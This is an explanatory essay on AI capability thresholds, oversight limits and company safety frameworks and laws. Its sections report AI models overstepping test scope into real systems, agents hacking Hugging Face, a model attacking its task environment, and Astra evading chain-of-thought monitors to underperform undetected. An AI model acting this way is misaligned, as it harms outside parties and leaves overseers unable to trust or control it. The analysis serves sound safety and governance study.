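If the small model scores 60 and the large model scores 90 when trained on correct labels, the gap is 30 points. A large model that scores 75 when trained on the small model's labels has recovered half of that gap. It would recover none of it if it copied the small model's mistakes.

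The large models usually did better than their supervisors. When trained with a method that encouraged it to trust its own confident answers, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks, even though its supervisor had roughly GPT-2's ability. It recovered much less of its full ability when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, a task closer to how companies actually shape a model's behaviour. Burns and colleagues also warned that a future model might imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. The result is therefore encouraging about drawing out knowledge a model already has, but less informative about whether a supervisor could catch a model that was working against it.

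Engels, Baek and colleagues studied that second situation in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They treated oversight as a game between a stronger model and a weaker one that tries to catch it or out-argue it, and rated the players with the Elo system used in chess. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated *G* points below an opponent has this chance of winning:

$$P(\text{win})=\frac{1}{1+10^{G/400}}$$

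Engels and colleagues estimated how often a weaker overseer would succeed against a system rated 400 Elo points higher in general ability. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debates, 13.5% for the party game Mafia (in which players try to identify hidden opponents), 10.0% for finding deliberately planted flaws in code, and 9.4% for a wargame. Success rates fell further as the gap widened. A 400-point gap normally gives the weaker player about a 9% chance of winning, so only debate helped the overseer much.

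One proposed remedy is for a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Each step is easier, but every step has to succeed. The table gives the chance of success across a total gap of 400 points in a simplified version of this scheme. In the last column, the overseer has a built-in advantage worth 400 points, perhaps because it can inspect the other model's reasoning.

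| Number of steps | No built-in advantage | Advantage of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

Extra steps help only if the overseer starts with an advantage, and even then too many make oversight worse. Engels and colleagues' games were simple, and a real company could use several overseers and take more time, but a 58% success rate would be far too low for preventing a catastrophe.

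Events in 2026 suggest that volume also limits human oversight. After discovering that some of its models had reached the internet during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of their activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan for signs of internet access, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and a second in which Claude reviewed them. A person who read one flagged transcript a minute would need about 77 years of full-time work. Most of those transcripts may have been easy to understand. Anthropic's staff are capable of the work, but there is so much of it that the company already needs AI to supervise AI.

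AI systems' work is also becoming harder to understand. According to METR (2026), agents can now recreate complex programs in another programming language without seeing the original code, in tasks that would take people weeks. A supervisor can check whether the copy generally works by comparing the two programs on many inputs, but this won't show how the copy handles untested inputs. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also reports concerns that GPT-6 Astra is harder than earlier models to monitor for misaligned behaviour.

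These results support the supervision argument's conclusion, but they don't support drawing a boundary at human level. A system less capable than its supervisors can produce more work than they can check, and a system far more capable than them may still produce proofs that a simple program can check.

### When mistakes can be corrected

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the best-known case that failures stop being useful. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they separate the period before an AI system is powerful enough to kill everyone from the period after. Engineers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with launching a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but can't reach for repairs once it is in space.

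The argument depends on two further assumptions. One is that a stronger system will behave differently in some important way that tests on weaker systems miss. For example, a system might behave well until it could get away with harmful behaviour. The other is that the first serious failure would leave people unable to respond.

Paul Christiano, who previously led alignment research at OpenAI, answered an earlier version of the argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters, but argued that they can learn from earlier attempts by creating small examples of the failures they fear, measuring how well they understand a model's inner workings, and using ordinary trial and error. He also expected progress to be gradual enough that somewhat weaker systems would transform the world and reveal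 many of the problems before any system could take control of it.

Christiano worried that nothing would force companies to act on what they learned. Unlike a collapsed bridge, which has to be rebuilt, a model with a known flaw may still sell well. He thought this made the problem much harder for institutions, though not much harder for science.

Events in 2026 fit his description rather well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and had it retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In four separate incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after a testing partner mistakenly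 connected its tests to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. In all these tests, the models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, which is standard when measuring that ability.

People found these failures, published them and changed their practices. The UK institute no longer enables internet access by default in such tests, and Anthropic notified everyone affected by the four incidents. Researchers can also look for failures before they happen. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues used simulations to study models that covertly changed code or helped users commit fraud. Christiano had this kind of learning in mind.

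The same events also show that this learning can be slow. One of the four incidents happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, after its first search had missed the relevant transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor security and partly to two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both problems in documents about earlier models but had not fixed them.

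Christiano is probably right that people learn a great deal from the failures of weaker systems. Whether they learn enough depends on how quickly they find each failure, how seriously companies treat it, and how long they have before the next model.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The feedback argument concerns that last condition. Suppose testers need six months to understand the failures of each new generation of models. If a new generation arrives every 12 months, they finish six months before the next one. If AI makes research four times faster but testing still takes six months, a new generation arrives every three months, and two more will have arrived by the time the testers finish with one.

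In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume that capability won't jump when inputs such as computing power and research effort rise gradually. They also accept that AI could make research effort rise very fast. Development could then pass through every intermediate stage, as Christiano expects, but spend very little time at each.

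How far the speed-up goes depends on how quickly further progress gets harder. Suppose the amount of research AI can do doubles in 12 months, and the extra research goes into the next doubling.

| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the first three doublings | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9 and about 7 months | Progress keeps accelerating |
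| Twice as much | 12, 12 and 12 months | Progress stays steady |
| 3 times as much | 12, 18 and 27 months | Progress slows down |

Ten doublings take less than four years in the first case and ten years in the second. The real figure is very uncertain, and chip shortages or slow experiments could hold progress back even if AI did all the thinking. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly notes that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

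The policy still singles out AI research as a danger because faster research could make every other threat it lists develop very quickly. According to the policy, AI systems might by then also be doing much of the research behind a company's safety assessments. Those assessments would need more careful checking, but people would have less time to do it. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August, fears that progress could go "from merely fast to uncontrollable" (Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*).

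A system doesn't have to match human researchers to speed up AI research. One that wrote good code but had poor judgment about what to study could still save researchers months if people supplied the judgment. METR's May review criticised Anthropic for overlooking the chance that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later found signs of a considerable speed-up at the company, although METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low.

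This argument gives the strongest reason of the four to act early. A company that waits until a system can do all of its researchers' work will have lost some of the time it needed.

### Weak at most things, dangerous at one

All four arguments are harder to apply to a jagged system. A developer has to show separately for each harm that the system is unable to cause it, because a system that does worse than professionals on most freelance projects may still be able to break into well-defended browsers, as GPT-6 Astra can.

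The inability argument may hold for a system alone but fail when the system has a human accomplice, who can supply what it lacks. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by considering users' strategies as well as the system's own.

A system at human level isn't automatically a catastrophic threat. Most people couldn't bring down a power grid if they tried. The few people capable of it usually need help, money and time, and they risk arrest. An AI system that matched one typical adult and worked under similar limits might be no more dangerous than a new employee.

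### Copies and access

An AI system may not have similar limits. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, each working faster than a person. In a week, a thousand copies that work ten times as fast as a person can do what would take one person about 190 years, if the job divides neatly.

Copies also get more attempts. If one attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. But attempts by copies of the same model aren't very independent. If a model fails at a task every time, as GPT-5 did at some of METR's tasks, running more copies won't help.

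More attempts also mean more chances to get caught, which is part of Anthropic's case for why its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of detection, and the first detection stops every copy, the chance of succeeding before being caught is only about one in six. This protection requires someone to be monitoring at the time. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic didn't notice its models' unintended internet access until events at OpenAI prompted it to review roughly 141,000 past test runs. Those events also involved many copies. Benton describes hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

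Access can matter as much as ability, so a mediocre system that controls a company's servers may need closer supervision than a brilliant one that can only answer questions. Mythos 5 would have had the same skills in a test without an internet connection, but it couldn't have affected anyone outside the test. The section on misaligned AI in Anthropic's policy applies to systems with "moderate" ability to pursue goals and deceive if people rely on them heavily and give them extensive access to sensitive assets.

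Access alone does not explain the incidents, because it accounts for how the models could act but not why they acted as they did. Anthropic first told the US Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from that position, according to Nathan Calvin's list of criticisms in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In its own later analysis, the company blamed both its security and its models.

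### No natural stop at human level

A threshold at human level would be more useful if AI systems were likely to stay near it for a while. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to AI systems surpassing that level. Human ability reflects brain size, lifespan and what evolution happened to favour, none of which limits an AI system.

For example, in the board game Go, programs and the best human players were fairly evenly matched for only a very short time. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. In October 2017 DeepMind reported that a successor, AlphaGo Zero, had beaten that version 100 games to none.

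Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can improve by playing against itself millions of times. Open-ended work rarely gives such clear feedback, and the models of late 2026 are still weaker at it than at tasks that do. Systems might therefore stay near human level for years in some fields and pass it within months in others. Where progress is fast, a safeguard that is ready only when a system reaches human level will probably be obsolete soon after.

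### Institutions as well as capability

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question how much capability should guide safety decisions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think changes in people and organisations, more than capability, will determine the pace of its effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence.

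On this view, the danger a system poses depends on how well its potential targets are defended, as well as on whether it is above or below human level. A model that can find flaws in software is far more dangerous to a hospital that takes a year to install updates than to one that takes a day. A government could reduce the risk by helping hospitals update faster, however capable the model is, and faster updates would also protect them from human attackers and from models that other companies release.

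The argument is strongest for effects that depend on wide adoption, because hospitals, courts and schools adapt slowly and a more capable model won't by itself change their rules. It is weaker for harms that need only a few willing people, since a criminal doesn't have to wait for an industry to reorganise. It is also weaker inside AI companies, which adopt their own models very quickly and where the feedback argument applies.

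Resilience also takes time to build, so Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's approach still requires anticipating what models will be able to do. A hospital preparing for AI-assisted attacks needs to know roughly when to expect them and what they might look like. The incidents of 2026 give some support to both sides. More capable models did more damage than weaker ones could have, but they reached real systems because people had connected them to the internet, and in one case nobody noticed for seven months.

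## How do AI companies tie safeguards to capability thresholds?

AI companies need time to prepare for more capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published a policy that names certain abilities in advance and sets out how the company will respond when a model has them. Anthropic (2026) calls these "if-then" commitments, meaning that if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, the company should introduce stricter safeguards.

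The three policies are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. All three are voluntary, though some laws now require large developers to publish such a framework. OpenAI (2026) explains in a separate document how it meets those legal duties.

### From a route to harm to a safeguard

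To write an if-then commitment, a company first identifies a route to severe harm, such as a biology graduate starting an epidemic. Most graduates lack the practical skills to do this, so the company names the model ability that would make it possible, for example coaching someone through laboratory work they couldn't do alone. Google calls this threshold a Critical Capability Level and defines it as the minimum set of abilities a model needs to cause severe harm in that way.

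Next, the company tests its models for the ability. Models improve between tests, so the company needs a margin to ensure that a model below the level today won't reach it before the next test. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels for this purpose. When a model crosses one, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response. If Google decides the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it can move the alert threshold instead.

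Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, set the safety margin below a threshold at a factor of six in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in efficiency. If a company tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a model that is a factor of six below a threshold at one test will be a factor of 1.5 below it at the next. But if better training methods unexpectedly double the gain, the increase is eightfold and the model crosses the threshold before the next test. In 2024 Anthropic dropped the fixed margin because the science of testing couldn't support a precise figure, and instead required a case that a model was far enough from the threshold.

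Once a model reaches a capability threshold, the company limits what people can do with it. The company also protects the model's weights, the files that contain it, because someone who stole them could remove the model's refusals and keep the dangerous ability.

OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model at its "High" level. For a model at its "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

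Each company also judges its own models. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can accept or reject the advice of an internal safety group.

### Biological weapons under three policies

All three companies have thresholds for biological weapons, which they combine with chemical weapons and, in Google's case, with radiological and nuclear ones.

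| Policy | Level | What the model can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Non-novel weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Filters on dangerous content, exemptions for trusted users, tests of the filters, and security controls |
| | Novel weapons | Replace a scarce specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon | At least the same protections, applied to more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers |
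| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High | Give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Safeguards against misuse before release, and security controls |
| | Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or run the whole process through laboratory equipment without human help | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Tracked | Help people with low to medium resources, creating a material risk of significant but not severe harm | Safeguards, and an assessment of the remaining risk before release |
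| | Critical | Help the same people enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | The same, plus a safety case and a recommended level of security |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower levels are very similar. Both concern someone with basic training who wants to make a known kind of weapon, and both call for safeguards against misuse and theft.

Google defines its levels by the harm that would follow. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by its size. For example, if a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, it would add 1,000 expected deaths a year. To apply this definition, Google has to estimate how much the model knows about biology, how many people would attempt an attack, and how often they would succeed. This definition is closer to what people care about, but it is harder to test, and Google gives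 no figure for "severe" harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic's level for novel weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19.

The policies differ most when a model can help experts. For example, a model might replace the one virologist a well-funded team couldn't recruit. If this enabled the team to develop a dangerous new pathogen, OpenAI's framework would require the company to stop developing the model until it had set a standard for safeguards. Anthropic would extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and advise governments on how to detect and respond to the threat. Google has no separate level for new weapons, so its response would depend on whether the team counted as having "low to medium" resources and on how much expected harm the model added.

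Anthropic recommends stronger security for the industry than it promises for itself. It thinks developers of models that could help create novel weapons would probably need security roughly equal to SL4, the second-highest of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. For its own models of this kind, it promises only protections at least as strong as its current ones. For models that reach its critical biological capability level, Google recommends security it calls level 2+, which is RAND's second level with added measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Google thinks the people such a model would help most are unlikely to be capable of stealing it.

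### People as a measure of danger

Companies often define their thresholds by comparison with people.

| Threshold | People used for comparison | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Significantly helps them |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | One of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists | Replaces them |
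| OpenAI, High self-improvement | A very capable mid-career research engineer | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as such an assistant would |
| Google, research automation | Any Google team working to improve AI | Does all of the team's work at a similar cost |
| Anthropic, research automation | All of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers | Replaces them, or dramatically speeds up AI progress |

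These are human-level thresholds only in the narrow sense that they name a group of people and a task.

The threshold for a model that can help people needs a different test from the threshold for one that can replace them. The test for help measures uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than without it. Uplift depends on the person as well as the model. Advice that is extremely useful to an experienced virologist may be useless to a graduate who has never worked in a laboratory, so a trial with the wrong volunteers could miss the danger. A test of whether a model can replace a specialist has to measure what the model can do by itself, including noticing and correcting its own mistakes.

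A measure of uplift also needs a baseline. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons assumes access only to the best models of 2023. Fixed baselines help companies avoid overlooking uplift that builds up gradually. If each new model raised a novice's chance of success by two percentage points, ten generations would raise it by 20 points, but a company that compared each model only with the one before would see ten small changes and might never strengthen its safeguards.

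Google can use its staff's experience and its own rate of progress as evidence of how close it is to the AI research thresholds, because it doesn't expect outsiders to work much harder than it does at using models to improve AI. In biology, a determined attacker might put more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google's testers do, so the tests have to be cautious.

### Why companies don't use an AGI score

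An AGI score would be a poor trigger for safeguards because models with the same score could need different ones. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires measures against misuse and theft for models with High biological capability. For High cybersecurity capability, it also requires measures against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company, because a model that could escape its test environment or disable monitoring might stop OpenAI from tracking any other risk. For High self-improvement capability, it lists only security controls.

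OpenAI closely tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure the ability with tests that closely follow the potential for harm.
- The harm would be severe.
- The harm is new, in that nobody could have caused it in the same way, on that scale or at that cost with the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate, or nobody would have a feasible way to stop it.

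General intelligence fits these criteria badly because it creates many paths to harm rather than one, and researchers don't agree on how to measure it. Companies still pay attention to broad ability, however. Google uses general benchmarks to help decide whether a new version of a model has improved enough to need a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities. It also considers abilities such as reasoning and tool use in its risk assessments, since these can make many harms easier.

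A framework that lists specific dangers can miss threats that aren't on the list. The first version of OpenAI's framework had a Critical level for a model persuasive enough to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because, it said, persuasion did not meet the criteria. It planned to address the risk through rules on political campaigning and investigations of misuse instead. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepts that society has to provide much of the response to persuasive AI, but he thinks OpenAI should still track it.

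Google does have a threshold for harmful manipulation, though it calls it exploratory and the research "nascent". It recommends only moderate security for models that reach the threshold, partly because the harm would develop slowly enough for society to respond. Google and OpenAI seem to agree that persuasion would do harm more slowly than a pathogen. Google's approach is safer, because a company with a provisional threshold at least has to keep testing whether its models can manipulate people.

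### From AI Safety Levels to version 3

The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels requiring stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in when it knew more about what future models could do. It later described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep risks acceptable. If a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle, the company would have to pause.

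Anthropic changed parts of this system well before 2026. In October 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, because it had concluded that a model with this ability at the level originally set didn't need ASL-3 protections. The same update added a threshold for AI research. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below.

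In May 2025, when Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that the biological threats these safeguards address would require many users to have access to an unguarded model. It considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets around a model's safeguards, than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it.

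Version 3, a complete rewrite from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are stricter, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". They generally require a developer to make a strong argument that its models are safe, rather than follow a fixed list of controls. Anthropic now uses the term ASL only for protections it already has.

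The rewrite also added two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that Anthropic grades its progress toward but doesn't treat as hard commitments. One goal is to find more ways around its own safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for reporting them. Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report, which has to assess the danger that remains with safeguards in place and explain why the benefits justify it.

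Anthropic credits the old policy with some successes. Having to meet ASL-3 before releasing certain models pushed the company to build better filters for chemical and biological content, which it did at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. But Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and this mostly didn't happen. Sometimes its own staff couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to convince anyone else.

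Anthropic also might not be able to meet the higher levels alone. RAND considers its strictest security level, SL5, "currently not possible" and thinks it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its commitment by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat the levels' purpose.

### The argument against pausing alone

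Anthropic's main argument for the change is that the danger to society depends on what all the companies building advanced AI do. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advances. The company that paused could also no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

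The argument is strongest for misuse, because a terrorist who needs an AI model will look for one with weak safeguards. If three companies offer equally capable models and only one improves its filters, the terrorist can use either of the other two. All three have to improve their filters to deny the terrorist a model.

The argument that one company's safeguards achieve little unless its competitors act too is weaker for harms that start inside a company. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster with a misaligned model. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If one company eliminated its own risk, the total would fall to about 7.8%, even if the other four changed nothing. A company that pauses might still make matters worse if its customers and researchers move to less careful competitors, but that depends on how many move and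 how long the pause lasts.

The argument is also a stronger objection to pausing than to other safeguards. Filters cost money and sometimes block legitimate work, but Anthropic has shown that a company can use them and still compete. It has kept its promise to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3, whatever its rivals do.

Google similarly expects some of its measures to protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them. It recommends security equivalent to RAND's SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams, but stresses that the whole field has to adopt that level of security.

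### Clauses that depend on competitors

Each company lets its competitors' behaviour affect its own safeguards, though not always in the same direction. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release any model above "medium risk".

When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it can consider the models already public. If another company's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing Google's model probably adds little danger. Google doesn't list this factor when it assesses safeguards against misalignment, which makes sense because a rival's misaligned model doesn't make Google's any safer.

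Google's security recommendations are more flexible. For any of its critical capability levels, including those for AI research, Google can use weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what others apply to similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of letting anyone download a model outweigh the risks.

Comparing a model with its rivals can undo the protection that a fixed baseline gives. Two companies could each release a poorly protected model and correctly point out that withdrawing it alone would barely reduce the risk, even though the two models together create nearly all of it.

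Anthropic's policy partly guards against this. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with competitors, it must publish that comparison and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. A decision that relies heavily on the comparison needs approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors.

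Some of Anthropic's commitments also become stricter in response to what its competitors do. The two that could require a delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
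| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can contain the risk | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table doesn't cover a close race in which some competitors have poor safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. Anthropic has not committed to delaying in that case. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the table doesn't cover, but it doesn't have to.

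The commitments also depend on evidence that Anthropic may never have, because competitors keep their unreleased models secret. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often not know enough to tell which situation it is in. Uncertainty about competitors can be a reason to continue under the current policy, whereas the 2023 policy made uncertainty about whether safeguards were adequate a reason to stop.

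### Has Anthropic's policy lost its force?

The best evidence that the old commitments mattered is Anthropic's own experience. The company says that having to meet ASL-3 led it to build stronger safeguards, and that making them a launch requirement made their importance clear to a growing organisation. A public goal that the company can miss without delaying a launch will probably have less influence when safety work competes with commercial deadlines.

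Anthropic seems aware of this danger and promises to try not to lower its roadmap goals just because it can't meet them. Critics could fairly object that the rewrite lowered the ambition of the whole policy in a similar way, partly because the requirements at higher levels were very hard for Anthropic to meet alone.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI, gives a mixed assessment. The researchers value the roadmap and the Risk Reports for their transparency, but note that both still depend largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. On balance, though, they would rather a company be honest about its limits than make promises it won't keep.

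The old promise was also less binding than it looked, because Anthropic could always revise its policy, and earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Nobody could enforce the public standard that Anthropic gave up in 2026, but it had some value because continuing without adequate safeguards would have looked like a broken promise and embarrassed the company.

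Anthropic's new policy makes some information harder to hide. The company has to acknowledge when it considers a model's risk significant, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. An outside reviewer has to examine the report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. These rules could help outsiders notice a bad decision, but they don't prevent the company from making one.

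### When a model reached OpenAI's highest level

OpenAI has had to apply its Critical level for cybersecurity to a real model. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached this level. As with biological weapons, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

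OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that didn't meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents hacked Hugging Face. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August and continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls.

This was a real sacrifice, and it shows that a threshold can change what a company does. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI complied fully with the framework, because the 2025 text doesn't define adequate safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI had to work out the standard while it already had a model that might need it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had described a similar problem at the High level, calling it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against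 misuse.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical level. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones. During that test Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws.

The evidence about safeguards was encouraging but incomplete. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses filters and monitors accounts, so the true figure could be much lower. OpenAI tested whether models would attack the systems around a very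 difficult task instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 attempted an attack in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

OpenAI relies partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, to catch dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 at controlling what appears in its chain of thought. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 to break safety rules. But the ability to underperform undetected matters for any policy based on thresholds, because a model that hid an ability could test below a threshold it had crossed.

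OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning, and initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported on 18 August that the company was already rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which it applied to Astra, because its models were approaching or reaching the critical levels. OpenAI itself decided that Astra was at the Critical level, determined what safeguards that required, and judged them good enough for release.

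## Where do laws and proposed limits draw the line?

Laws take some decisions about safeguards away from AI companies. Most of these laws set thresholds based on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. The European Union, California and New York all do this. The US federal government has instead judged models one at a time, and some campaigners want governments to forbid AGI or superintelligence altogether.

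### Why lawmakers count calculations

Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, but a developer has to plan the training compute in advance to book enough chips. After training, an auditor can check the amount of compute from the number of chips, how long they ran and how busy they were. Experts can argue for months about whether a model would help someone make a weapon, but they should get similar figures for its compute. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and most small companies.

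A common estimate of a language model's training compute is:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to learn from the result.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for the most advanced models but below California's threshold of 10²⁶. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, was about this size.

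A large cluster passes both thresholds quickly. If each of the 100,000 chips that OpenAI used to train Astra did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, together they would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours and 10²⁶ in about 12 days.

### What the laws require

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | About 10²³ operations, if the model can generate language, images or video | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | August 2025 |
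| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations | The same, plus testing, reducing serious risks, reporting serious incidents and security | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; the strictest duties also require revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework, a report on each new model, and incident reports within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as California's | Similar, but with incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |

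The EU's figures are presumptions. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is a systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this above 10²⁵ operations. A developer can try to rebut the presumption. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) note that the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. A model can exceed the lower figure, 10²³ operations, without counting as general-purpose. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the example of a model that can only transcribe speech.

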